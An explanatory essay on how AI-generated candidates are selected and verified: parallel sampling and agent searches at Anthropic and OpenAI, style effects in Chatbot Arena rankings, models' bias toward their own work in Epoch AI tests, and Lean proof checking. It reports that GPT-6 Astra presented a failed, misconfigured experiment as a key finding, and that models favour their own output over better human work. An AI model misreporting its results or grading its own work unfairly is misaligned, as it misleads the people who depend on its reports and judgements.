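Companies seldom publish the candidates their commercial systems rejected, so outsiders lack the record of correct and incorrect answers that researchers have when they test selection methods on stored samples. The public evidence consists of companies' descriptions of their systems, users' votes, graded office work, and proofs that anyone can check by computer.

### How laboratories choose among parallel attempts

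When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it also described experiments in which the model worked on a question many times in parallel. According to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), its researchers could choose an answer without knowing the correct one by taking a majority vote, asking another language model (such as a second copy of Claude) to check the work, or using a learned scoring function.

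The system scored 84.8% on GPQA, and 96.5% on its physics questions, using a scoring model, compute equivalent to 256 independent samples, and up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning. It kept improving after majority voting levelled off, so the scoring model must have recognised some correct answers that were not the most common ones.

Anthropic does not disclose how it trained the scoring model or whether that model read the full reasoning or only the answer. Outsiders cannot test whether length or layout affected the choice without the rejected candidates and their scores. Anthropic also did not offer parallel sampling in the released model, so customers did not receive the system that scored 84.8%.

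OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a far larger search. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI used agents, which are copies of a model that can run code and send one another messages. The search went roughly as follows:

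1. OpenAI gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.
2. One group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, so OpenAI moved agents from other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.
3. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts.
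4. After 88 hours, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof that the flow can break down. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it.

The agents built on one another's work, so this was not best-of-N. Much of the selection happened in the third step, before there was a complete proof to check. OpenAI does not say how Codex decided which insights were useful, or how many finished proofs were wrong. Lean would still reject a false proof, but a bad choice in the third step could discard an idea that would have worked, and nobody would notice.

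People could not have made these choices by reading everything. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 740 years to read it all without stopping.

### Style in human votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group behind the site, estimated how much of each model's rank came from the style of its answers.

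The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength, β, chosen to predict the votes as well as possible. Style control adds a term for each style feature:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_k z_k))).

Here z_k is the difference between the two answers on feature k, and γ_k is the effect of that feature on the vote. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two values, then rescales it so the effects can be compared. Before rescaling, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The style-controlled ranking orders models by β from this second regression.

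| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

Length has by far the largest effect on which answer wins. When two equally strong models give answers that differ by one rescaled unit of length, the longer answer wins 56% of the time. The same difference in lists gives the answer with more lists a 51% win rate.

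Leaving length out of the regression more than triples the coefficient for lists. Longer answers presumably contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists then includes part of the effect of length. The coefficient for length could likewise include part of the effect of a variable missing from the regression, such as how complete an answer is.

Although these effects were modest, controlling for them changed some models' rankings a lot. Four of the models in the next table were tied for sixth place before LMSYS controlled for style.

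| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for markdown | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

A later analysis by Arena, the site's current name, also controlled for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted into five levels from very negative to very positive. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Unlike Arena's voters, the 2026 LLM judges penalised even a cheerful tone in the style experiments.

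The voters were asked which answer they preferred, and style can be part of what makes an answer useful, so these results don't show that they were wrong. Someone who asks the divisibility question may prefer a solution that explains why the multiples of 6 must be subtracted twice over the bare line "50 + 33 − 32 = 51", although both give the right answer. Tone can also be the point of a request. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and Arena suggests this is because some users ask a model to make fun of them.

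The analysis is also observational, as both LMSYS and Arena acknowledge. Writing out the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. If one model's long answers are more complete, controlling for length underrates that model. LMSYS proposed randomised trials to separate the effects of length and quality.

To show that raters are wrong, we need answers with known faults. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers. The raters scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This is much stronger evidence of misplaced priorities than the Arena votes, though a reader might still reasonably prefer a full answer with one small error to an answer too short to use.

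Developers can also tailor a model to the voters. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that the experimental Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer, but did not explain how Meta had customised it. Arena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, added Meta's public version to the site and changed its rules. The experimental model fell under Arena's controls, which suggests that style accounted for some of its success, but the votes can't show whether its answers were also less accurate.

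### Models that prefer their own work

A model that chooses among its own candidates is judging text it wrote, and tests at the research group Epoch AI suggest that models may not do this fairly. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. They scored each result by the share of requirements it met, using the standards they apply to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

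GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This error would be hard to catch from the written report alone, because a judge would have to question how the experiment was set up.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The models also relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

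A model's preference for its own writing does not necessarily worsen its choice among its own candidates. Suppose a model writes two drafts that deserve 6 and 7 points out of 10, a person writes one that deserves 8, and the model adds 2 points to anything of its own. It rates the three drafts 8, 9 and 8. It still picks the better of its own two drafts because both get the same bonus, but if the person's draft is included, it wrongly picks its own 7-point draft over the person's.

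The same bonus does more harm when the model decides whether a draft is good enough. If it stops at the first draft it rates 8 or higher, it may submit the one that deserves 6 and never write the better one. That would fit the models' reliance on first attempts, but Epoch's results don't establish that the bonus caused it.

A model would also choose badly among its own candidates if the bonus were larger for some than for others. For example, it might favour whatever most resembles its usual writing. On the divisibility question, it would then tend to choose 67, its most common answer, as a majority vote does. Comparing a model's output with human work cannot show whether this happens. An experimenter would need several candidates from one model, each known to be correct or incorrect, and a second judge whose choices could be compared with the model's.

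Epoch's judgment of quality may also partly reflect its own taste. One task was to design a graphic in Epoch's style, where a model could lose points for reasons that would not matter elsewhere. But according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own work and could make it stronger.

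### Proof checking as a verifier

In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can verify a model's formal proof without relying on the model's own evaluation of it. Lean checks only whether the steps obey the rules, so the proof's wording, layout and author do not affect the result.

This makes a large difference when correct candidates are rare. Suppose that one attempted proof in a million is correct, and that an LLM judge accepts 90% of correct proofs and only 0.1% of wrong ones. Fewer than one in a thousand of the proofs it accepts would be correct. If a checker never accepts an invalid proof, every proof it accepts is correct, however rare correct proofs are, provided that the formal statement is the right one. More attempts then raise the chance of finding a correct proof without adding any risk of accepting a wrong one.

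The quality of the writing was a poor guide to correctness in work that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge did on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), Buckmaster calls the first AI-written proof "the most horrendous I have ever read". By August 22 the pair had a proof verified in Lean. A judge that rewarded clear writing might have discarded the early drafts.

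According to Quanta Magazine, people still have to confirm that the formal statement is logically equivalent to the one mathematicians meant to prove. In work on fluid equations, a great deal can depend on one condition. In 2013, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found that the Euler equations can break down in a cylinder, but the wall may be responsible. By 2023, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had shown a breakdown under an outside force that was not smooth. The Navier–Stokes prize problem has no walls and requires any outside force to be smooth.

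If someone had left the word "smooth" out of the formal statement, Lean could have accepted a valid proof of a different theorem. A large search would make this mistake more dangerous, because the wrong statement may be easier to prove and thousands of agents would probably find a proof of it. Sampling more candidates cannot correct the error, since every accepted proof would prove the same wrong statement.

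Checking the statement is still far less work than checking the proof. People need to do it only once, however many agents are searching, and they can do it before the search begins. OpenAI's proof establishes versions C and D in the official description of the prize problem, so anyone can compare the formal statement with the published text.

Formal proofs used to be too laborious for routine use. Producing them was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently, according to Cook (2026) in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. OpenAI published its Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result on the same day as the written proof, and Cook notes that several other conjectures settled with AI have also come with formal proofs. But OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the computing for the Navier–Stokes search cost several million dollars.

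Human reviewers now concentrate on checking the statement and understanding the result. OpenAI also has an AI-made proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the nuclear forces. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists OpenAI appointed affirmed the Lean version. Lean had already checked the steps, so the physicists presumably helped most by confirming that the definitions and final statement express the intended physics. As of mid-November, OpenAI had not released the 1,147-page written proof, so other specialists could not yet study the argument in that form.

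Experts can also check a written proof without Lean by reworking the argument themselves. They can then see whether it answers the intended question and explain it to others. But they can overlook an error, and a few people who can verify one paper could not check the output of 10,000 agents.
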